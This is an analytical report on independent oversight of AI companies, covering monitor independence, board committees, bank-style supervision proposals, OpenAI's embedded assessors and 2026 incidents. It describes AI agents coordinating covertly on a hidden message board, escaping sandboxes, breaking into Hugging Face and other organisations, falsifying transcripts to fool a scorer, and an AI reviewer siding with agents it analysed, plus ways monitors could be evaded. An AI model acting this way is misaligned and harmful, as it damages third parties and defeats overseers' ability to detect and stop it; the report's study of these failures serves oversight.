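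A monitor can easily meet some of the conditions for independence without meeting the others. If a university researcher with a public grant monitors a shop's AI agent, the shop's head of sales cannot cut the researcher's funding, but the researcher may see only the transcripts that the shop chooses to send. A consultant with full access to the logs can form an independent view of the agent but could lose the contract for reporting it.

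### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing employees acting as the FAA's authorised representatives did much of the safety analysis and certification work for the 737 MAX.

Boeing was under pressure to move fast because its rival Airbus had announced a new version of the A320. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. If the FAA accepted the 737 MAX as a variant of the older 737, airlines could also avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. The flight-control software behind two crashes that killed 346 people began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing gave it more authority during development, and an assessment found each change acceptable.

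The representatives were not financially independent, because they worked for Boeing. But a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled the agency's own engineers, who did not work for Boeing, when they raised concerns about the certification process. Barkett and colleagues blame decades of mostly successful collaboration, during which the FAA's trust in Boeing replaced independent checks. A public salary is therefore not enough to make a monitor independent if the monitor's managers trust the company too readily.

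Delegating the work had a practical advantage because the people who design an aircraft know it best. The same is true of AI. Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to evaluate the most advanced models comes from building them, so it accumulates inside the companies, and outsiders fall further behind each year. An outside monitor will have to rely on the company's staff for some explanations, and needs enough access and skill to check a sample of them independently.

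### An officer on the company's staff

An internal officer, like a hospital's radiation safety officer, is on site every day and can learn how the work normally goes. But management appoints, pays and can dismiss the officer.

Banks use mathematical models for decisions such as how much to lend, and they have each model validated by people who neither built it nor depend on it. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, set out this approach in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). They called the aim "effective challenge", which depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a model's launch has the wrong incentive, and one whom the model's owners can ignore has no influence. Validators are often bank employees, but their checks are more credible because government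 supervisors can examine how well the bank validates its models. Most AI companies have no outside supervisor to examine the work of their internal safety staff.

AI companies' published policies seldom describe an officer of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent overall and 0 per cent for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk.

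| What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|
| Dedicated risk executive, median | 0% |
| Dedicated risk executive, Anthropic | 75% |
| Dedicated risk executive, G42, Cohere and Microsoft | 25% each |
| Involvement of internal audit | 0% for seven of the twelve companies |
| Risk governance as a whole, median | 20% |
| Risk governance if one company adopted the best practice of every other | 75% |

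The last two rows show that companies could do much better by copying one another. The gap between current and best practice was wider for governance than for any other area the researchers scored, perhaps because other industries already offer models to follow.

The scores measure written commitments, so they may be too low for a company whose policy doesn't mention its capable risk officer, or too high for one whose officer is ignored. Scoring also involved judgement, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But the wording matters legally, because under California's SB-53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Many companies write that they "may consider" measures such as pausing development, and it is hard to prove that a company has broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who in these companies has the final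 decision or a veto.

### A committee of the board

Board members are less involved in the work than an internal officer, and the chief executive usually can't dismiss them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

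There is little public evidence that the committee has used this power. OpenAI does not credit the committee in any of its accounts of its 2026 pauses. The committee may still have had some influence, because a company that expects a refusal can withdraw a model before the vote. But outsiders cannot tell a committee that prevents bad proposals from one that approves everything. A power over releases would also come too late to prevent harm during training or internal testing.

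The committee's voting rule matters too. Suppose each of five members recognises 60 per cent of dangerous releases and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One member acting alone | 60% | 5% |
| A majority of the five | 68% | 0.1% |
| Any one of the five | 99% | 23% |

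A majority rule almost eliminates false alarms but lets through about a third of the dangerous releases. Giving every member a veto catches nearly all of the dangerous releases but also blocks almost a quarter of the safe ones. NASA's mission control uses vetoes in the minutes before a launch, when a "no-go" from any one station holds the rocket. Launch delays are often short, so a false alarm may do less harm there than at a company with a model to sell.

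Real committee members are unlikely to make independent errors, because they read the same briefing from the same managers. If the briefing leaves out a danger, giving every member a veto will not help the committee catch it. The committee therefore needs a source of information that management does not control, such as a monitor who reports to it directly.

### Supervisors in banks

Bank supervisors have more power than any monitor now working in an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a system in which supervisors work inside banks and are paid by the state or from a levy on banks. A bank that dislikes a supervisor's decision can't withhold its share of the levy.

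Supervisors can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order. They can freeze a product, block a dividend, require a bank to raise more capital, or ultimately withdraw its licence. They use the milder powers far more often. A bank takes a warning seriously because it believes an order could follow.

That effect depends on the supervisor being willing to act. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. It had broad powers and had used many of them, but never the most severe one. Afterwards, FINMA said it needed stronger powers. A supervisor with too few powers needs a new law, while one that hesitates may need a rule that makes it explain why it has not acted.

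Such hesitation is understandable, because closing a large bank can cause the panic that the supervisor wants to prevent. An AI supervisor could face the same difficulty if thousands of hospitals and companies relied on one developer's model. A good backup would make it easier to stop the model, as it would in the emergency department that uses AI to rank patients.

Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, supervised its members without relying on law. It examined members when rumours spread about them, published what it found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that AI companies could begin with a contract and leave legislation for later. But a bank that left the clearing house lost the services and reputation that came with membership, and an AI company that left a voluntary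 scheme might lose much less.

The table compares the four arrangements in their usual form.

| | Internal officer | Board committee | Outside team inside the company | State supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Management | The board | The team's own organisation, often with the company's approval | The state |
| Who pays | The company | The company or its parent | The company, donors or a shared fund | Taxpayers, or a levy |
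| Who can end the arrangement | Management | The board | The company, when the contract allows | The state |
| Knowledge of daily work | Good | Poor | Depends on access | Fairly good if resident |
| Power to stop | Whatever management grants | May cover releases | Usually none | Set by law |

These arrangements can be combined. An internal officer could order urgent stops, an outside team could check for problems the officer missed, and a board committee or state supervisor could protect both from dismissal.

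### A supervisor the company cannot dismiss

In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed putting an independent team inside each leading AI company, with the same access as an employee. All participating companwould pay into a fund, and an independent body would use it to pay the teams. No company would choose or pay the people who scrutinise it.

A concern would go to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. One person, who does not report to the chief executive and whom the company can't dismiss, would hold the power to stop a short, published list of actions:

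- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of ability;
- letting agents work outside a sandbox, meaning an isolated computing environment.

The company would also publish who holds each power, who can override them, and which body must be told about an override. It could do this without waiting for its competitors. The monitor's power to stop a system would need a contract, and the researchers think a lasting arrangement would need a law.

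A simple calculation shows what the shared fund would achieve. Let F be the monitor's annual budget, s the share that one company pays, and w the probability that the company withdraws its money after an unwelcome stop. Then

expected loss from a stop = w × s × F

If a monitor gets its entire $10 million budget from one funder, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the funder withdraws, the expected loss is $3 million. The proposal would cap each contributor's share of the independent body's funding at 20 per cent. If the same cap applied to the monitor's budget, the expected loss from any one funder's withdrawal would be at most $600,000.

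The fund gives less protection against an interest that all the contributors share. If all the companies leave because they dislike a new safety rule, the monitor again loses all its funding. The proposal would also raise money from large investors, who depend less on any one company. But many of them own shares in the AI industry and may want development to continue.

The time limits are too long for emergencies. If each of the three recipients has 24 hours to respond, a decision on a concern could take three days, while an agent that leaves its sandbox can do damage in minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore mention a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. They leave the length of the stop and the evidence it requires to a later stage.

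The independent body is the least developed part of the plan. In the main text, it manages the fund, hears disputes the board has not resolved, and decides whether to extend a stop. But the body's term sheet describes five to seven members who judge companies' public answers about who can stop their systems. It would not evaluate models or certify them as safe, and it would dissolve after two years if nobody took part. The body would need technical staff or advisers to decide whether a training run should stay stopped, and the term sheet does not provide them.

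Rosenbacke and colleagues offer their plan as a starting point and warn that their examples from other fields do not prove it would work for AI. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they could benefit if companies adopted it.

### How a partial version fails

A company could adopt the word "supervisor" and change little else. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect exceptions in the access agreement to grow until they cover the parts that matter. The company might also set triggers that would never be met, such as a stop that applies only to training runs ten times larger than any it plans.

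The team could also be formally independent while the company decides who joins it and when its contract ends. The researchers suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions. Andersen approved Enron's accounts, and both firms collapsed.

To make such failures easier to spot, they ask every company to name a person with the power to stop its systems, the date the arrangement began, and a number that someone else can check. The company must also show that it has used or tested the stop under independent observation, or say that it has not. The kitchen shop could meet this last condition by having its monitor pause the refund agent once a month while someone from finance watches.

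A high number of stops is not reliable evidence of success, because it may mean either that the monitor is alert or that the company's earlier checks are poor. A better measure is how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them.

### Confidentiality, competence, accountability and deadlock

Companies have a legitimate reason to limit what outsiders see. A monitor may read source code worth billions, and a record of why a model was dangerous could help somebody misuse it. Even the published map would show outsiders whom to pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing that each decision was made and what its outcome was, but leaving the evidence with the supervisor, so readers would have to trust the supervisor's interpretation of it.

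Competence is harder to arrange, because people able to judge the most advanced models have often worked for the companies that build them, or hope to. A waiting period before a monitor can take a job at the company would weaken the incentive to please a future employer, though it might also discourage good candidates. Skilled monitors also need enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face had six days on site. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

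A monitor who can halt a company's most expensive work must also be accountable to someone. If the monitor's employer judges the monitor only by the harms that got through, the monitor will stop too much, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging whether each decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. They would also record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act, which might have forced an earlier discussion about Credit Suisse. They accept that every checker needs another checker and that this chain has no end.

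If the monitor and the company disagree and neither gives way, the outcome depends on whether the stop expires by default. If an emergency stop expires after 48 hours unless the independent body extends it, the company can win by waiting when the body is slow or divided. If the stop lasts until the body lifts it, a divided body could keep safe work halted for months. A company that loses $5 million a day would lose $150 million in a 30-day dispute over a false alarm. The stopping rule suggests different defaults for different actions. A product release can usually wait for the body to decide, but a halt that disrupts hospitals should end sooner unless somebody renews it.

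Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a stop to years of work might also withdraw from the contract, restructure, or move the work to another country. They want insurers, customers and suppliers of computing power to do business only with supervised companies. They would also delay the stop until a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to join would not fall behind those that had not.

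### Promises in September 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, citing bank supervision as a model. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that month. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcomed Anthropic's plan but noted that it left out the separate funding, the series of increasingly severe powers, and the ability to act that make bank supervision work.

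On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and its reported terms do not let the auditor stop anything. It may still have had some effect, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its later assessments support its commitments under the accord.

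OpenAI had also published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, which include giving a company time to fix problems before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker, but customers need to know at once if the finding is that they should stop using a model.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

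In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls "embedded assessors", its term for embedded evaluators.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
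| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

The assessors will see far more than outsiders normally do. Depending on the task, OpenAI may give them unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes plans to look at training and internal use as well as formal tests, which could reveal problems that a pre-release evaluation would miss.

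The limits on contact with staff attracted the most criticism. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

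Suppose an engineer who is not on the approved list notices that a monitor was switched off during a training run and mentions it to an assessor in the lift. The assessor must now tell OpenAI before asking for details. The engineer may not want managers to know who raised it, so the engineer's safest choice is to say nothing.

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on the thezvi blog, allow it to publish what an approved employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

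OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, was glad that it had voluntarily chosen credible organisations, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

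In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report publicly which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

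Under these terms, Transluce is more independent of OpenAI in some ways than in others. OpenAI gives it computing power, equipment and office space but no money, so it is more financially independent than most auditors. It is partly independent technically, because it can use some of its own tools, but only on the models OpenAI provides. It is least independent managerially, because OpenAI controls who comes in and what they may see.

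Goodfire has a different potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

Transluce's agreement connects its assessors to the Safety and Security Committee, which could use its power to delay a model if an assessment finds it too dangerous to release. The committee will receive the full findings, including whatever OpenAI removes from the public version, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it directly. But Transluce will deliver its report after a six-week project, and the published terms do not mention an urgent way to report a hazard that its staff notice sooner.

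### The October dismissals

The rules on staff contact matter more because the month before, in early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the dismissed researchers. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.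 Wang warned that colleagues would now be afraid to speak. The three sent a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others.

OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their letter. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would go ahead with outside assessments. An earlier statement to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also accused the three of mishandling information outside the company's procedures.

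OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone who raises real concerns can also break a confidentiality rule. A company must be able to act against employees who leak secrets. But when the company alone investigates and decides, its staff can't tell a fair dismissal from a punishment for speaking up, and may keep quiet. An independent body could have examined the evidence in confidence and checked whether the stated reason was sound.

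In the dispute, the employee who had helped the outside investigators most directly lost his job, although the investigators kept theirs. A contract that protects a monitor from dismissal should therefore also protect employees who give the monitor information, at least until someone independent has reviewed the case.

### Whether any outsider can stop anything

The published terms do not let OpenAI's assessors halt a training run, a release or an agent. They can investigate, report to the company and publish within limits. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything, and OpenAI's November programme did not change that.

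Governments have somewhat more power. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power covers only models on the European market, so it would not help a monitor who sees an agent misbehaving during training in California. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called a loss of control. A court might eventually order the company to change how it works, but not in time to interrupt an incident.

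Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, though they have not yet settled the details of that access. If they also agree that Transluce can require a pause while the Safety and Security Committee considers an urgent finding, an outsider would for the first time hold a small part of the authority to stop OpenAI's work.

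## The 2026 incidents as a test of monitoring

An outside monitor with the power to require a pause would have had several occasions to use it at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's own staff saw signs of trouble three times in the weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. They let the work continue twice and stopped it once, for about two days.

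The agents came from training runs and tests. The most important test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have.

OpenAI published a technical report on the case on 26 August. On the same day, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, published a brief that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise.

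### From the first message to the halt

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they concluded | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | Nothing |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the messages and internet access, but not their wider significance | Nothing that OpenAI has disclosed |
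| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the service and scanned the research network | A security tool flagged the scan. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the messages. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | Nothing |
| 4–5 July | The service failed under the agents' heavy use | Responders found the unauthorised administrator access | The service, and some tests until 7 July |
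| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board | Nobody, on OpenAI's account | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were | The agents' access to Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and, a day later, connected it to Hugging Face | ExploitGym, then most network access from the research environment |
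| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack, along with related models | Responders found one version still running after the first shutdown | The model family, including the overlooked version on 29 July |

According to the UN panel's brief, engineers did not understand the May traffic until an audit in July. OpenAI researchers first publicly described the agents' messages on 5 August, and the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation* then reported that humans had not noticed the collaboration. OpenAI's later report shows that people had noticed parts of it, once in May and once in June.

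Hugging Face did better than OpenAI with less information. It contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face also reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that OpenAI did not yet know its own agents were responsible.

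OpenAI discovered the break-in partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, and this activity had not contributed to the break-in. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Without that activity, OpenAI might have learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face traced it to OpenAI.

### Whether a checklist would have listed it

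Any reasonable checklist would have included unauthorized internet access. The kitchen shop's list includes it as a form of contact with unapproved outside systems, and OpenAI had designed its network controls with that risk in mind.

Messages between agents are a less obvious hazard. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official tool, so a message from one agent to another is not alarming in itself. But these agents were working on separate tasks and had no permission to communicate. A hazard analysis that listed what each agent could write and another could read might have caught this. An open item for unexplained actions, like the one on the refund checklist, would have covered it too. OpenAI is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such cases, including unauthorised coordination between agents.

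No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them reason for longer. A monitor who knew this could have started with long transcripts from unsolved tasks, but OpenAI worked out the figures only afterwards.

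### What the monitor could have seen

The failure was visible in the agents' messages, which were in readable English, and in their chains of thought, which were frank. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the July message board. METR counts about 1,200 agents that used this board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

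OpenAI monitored chains of thought at the time, but mostly those of coding agents that its staff used, and much less those of models in training and testing. Checking a random sample of transcripts could have filled part of this gap. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, then 2.4 per cent of them had used the board by 13 July, and a sample of 125 transcripts would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of theirs. But only 76 agents had posted six hours after the first message, so the monitor would have needed about 2,000 transcripts for the same chance at that point. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so software would have had to do most of the reading.

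Checking the shared service directly would have been quicker, because nearly all the messages were there. For the same reason, the refund agent's monitor reads the payment service's records as well as the transcripts.

When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly level, while more serious kinds, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Anyone tracking only the overall rate could have missed this increase.

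### The decision on 27 June

On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, the alert reached the people on call, and they traced it to the right test. They also saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not published their reasons, but one may be that ExploitGym tells agents to attack software, so an alert about attack-like behaviour is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Suppose 1 run in 100 involves a serious escape, and that a network scan occurs in 60 per cent of those runs and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a scan raises the probability of an escape only to about 3 per cent. If messages between supposedly isolated agents occur in 60 per cent of escapes and 1 per cent of harmless runs, the ratio is 60 and such messages raise the probability to about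 38 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the messages deserved more attention than the scan that led to their discovery.

The stopping rule supports the same conclusion. METR estimates that its investigation used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. If a pause would have cost $100,000 in idle computers and late results, and would have averted only METR's expense, it was worthwhile at any probability above 25 per cent. In the invented example, the messages raise the probability above that threshold, but the scan alone does not. Nobody could have known the full loss in June, but it was larger than METR's bill because OpenAI also had to rebuild systems and stop training some models. For a loss of $5 million, the threshold would have been 2 per cent.

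Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's own account is milder, conceding that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". How harshly to judge the on-call staff depends on how many similar alerts they had investigated that month and found harmless, a number OpenAI's report does not give.

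### The report that did not arrive

Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, and one team had seen part of the information about it in May. But on 5 and 6 July, when OpenAI was dealing with the failed service, its leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

This resembles the night before the Challenger launch, when the concern about the O-rings reached some managers but not Arnold Aldrich. Thiokol's engineers had argued for a delay, however, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have argued for a stop in May or June. People send a warning up a reporting line only after someone has judged an observation to be a warning. A rule requiring staff to report certain observations, whatever they thought of them, would have removed the need for that judgment. OpenAI intends to introduce triggers of this kind and to decide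 in advance who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it.

### Whether there was time

People had plenty of time to act before the break-in. The first confirmed leak of data from Hugging Face, on 11 July, came 46 days after the first sighting in May and two weeks after the decision of 27 June.

OpenAI stopped some of the work on 5 July. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given them control. The rebuilt service came online on 6 July without the old messages, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

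The stop worked, but the restart failed because OpenAI had repaired one fault in a program without changing the agents' tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI could have met NIST's standard for lifting a stop-work order by running a few dozen agents on unsolved tasks and reading what they did before launching tens of thousands.

There was much less time on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems, and by 15:59 they fully controlled one of the machines the service ran on. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under the rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff would have had to pause the activity by about 12:33 unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

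Anyone trying to pause the work would first have needed to know what to pause, and OpenAI connected the alert to ExploitGym only later. The company is building a tool that can halt all work of one type at once. A complete list of what is running would also help, because a version of the model turned up on 29 July, six days after its whole family had reportedly been shut down.

The most abrupt stop in the case came at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, when a large share of the agents ended at the same moment. They included all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know which, and nobody has publicly explained the stop. Activity fell steeply, so the largest reduction in the attack from OpenAI's side may have been an accident.

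### Records that the agents falsified

A monitor who relied on the transcripts would also have had to deal with falsified records. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined (about 7 per cent), METR found that agents had made the record show something other than what they had done. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up that check. METR saw no sign that these falsifications were meant to fool people, and the agents showed little interest in changing their chains of thought.

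OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR found false entries in transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two claims may concern different copies or different kinds of tampering, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. METR also warns that its automated search missed some cases, and that more skilful falsification would be harder to detect.

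A monitor can't use a transcript as its only evidence if even a small share is falsified. The network's records helped Hugging Face and OpenAI match their investigations because OpenAI's service appeared in both sets of logs.

### What a monitor might have changed

Everything so far rests on records or on the companies' accounts of them, but what a safety monitor would have done is conjecture. It is also conjecture when OpenAI says it believes its new system for monitoring chains of thought would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

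That claim is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about their plans. But OpenAI made it after studying what those agents wrote, and its report does not estimate how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. Paging someone would not have been enough by itself either. An alert had reached the right people on 27 June, and they let the run continue.

A monitor with stop authority would have had occasion to act on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, before the break-in. If each occasion had an independent 40 per cent chance of leading to a lasting halt, the overall chance would have been 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. The true figure would probably have been lower, because a monitor who accepted an innocent explanation in May would have been inclined to accept it again in June.

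The earliest stop might also have been the most useful, because OpenAI was training the main model during the weeks when agents were using the message board and reaching the internet. In some training tasks, the model earned rewards after going out of bounds, which made it more likely to do so again. A halt in May could therefore have changed what the model learned, but by July a halt could only have interrupted its actions.

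An automated monitor might have been too lenient. METR analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change.

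One commenter in the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* worried that if agents divide up a forbidden project, no single transcript may reveal it, and an employee who reads only summaries of hundreds of transcripts may not recognise the pattern. In July most of the transcripts were incriminating enough on their own, but those of later models may not be.

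### Anthropic's search of 141,000 transcripts

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anadolu reported that the evaluations dated back to April, so the oldest case may have gone unrecognised for about three months.

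The search shows the value of keeping transcripts. If each of the first three incidents was in a single transcript, someone who read 1,000 of the 141,000 at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. A search with a clear target could cover the whole collection and identify those the models had harmed, so that Anthropic could tell them.

A retrospective search finds only what the people designing it think to look for. In METR's investigation, for example, OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by signs of the intrusion. A second search, for traces of the message board, found 1,196, and METR substantially revised its account. This search was simple, but only someone who already knew about the board could have designed it.

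The number of incidents found is therefore a minimum. If a search finds n incidents and catches a share r of all incidents, the total is roughly n / r. Finding three incidents would suggest a total of four if r is 75 per cent, or ten if r is 30 per cent. Either the first search missed the fourth incident, or the incident was outside the transcripts it covered. Anthropic could estimate r by planting known cases among the transcripts, as the kitchen shop does with dummy refunds.

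Such a search also cannot show that a live monitor would have caught the same events. The people who searched in July knew what had happened at OpenAI and had time to examine each result. A monitor in April would have had to pick out the same behaviour without that example, among other alerts, and quickly enough to interrupt it.

### The Medicare portal and the cases nobody has found

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and reported it to the Australian government in September, at least two months after the access. If the access had exposed patients' records, an immediate report would have given the government a chance to limit the damage. A monitor can shorten the delay between discovery and reporting only if it has authority to notify people outside the company,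 or if the company has a duty to notify them.

These cases are a poor sample of incidents because of how they became public. The OpenAI agents crashed a service, attacked a company that kept good logs, and set off an alert in OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's announcement. Agents that only copied a few files would have been much less likely to appear in these accounts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Until they do, nobody can calculate what share of incidents monitors catch.

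The settings were unusual too. In the Hugging Face case, the models ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard instructions and software for customers reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside ExploitGym's scope more than 100-fold. Failure rates from such tests should therefore not be applied directly to a refund agent. The failures of judgement and reporting are more likely to carry over, because they concern how people handled an alert.

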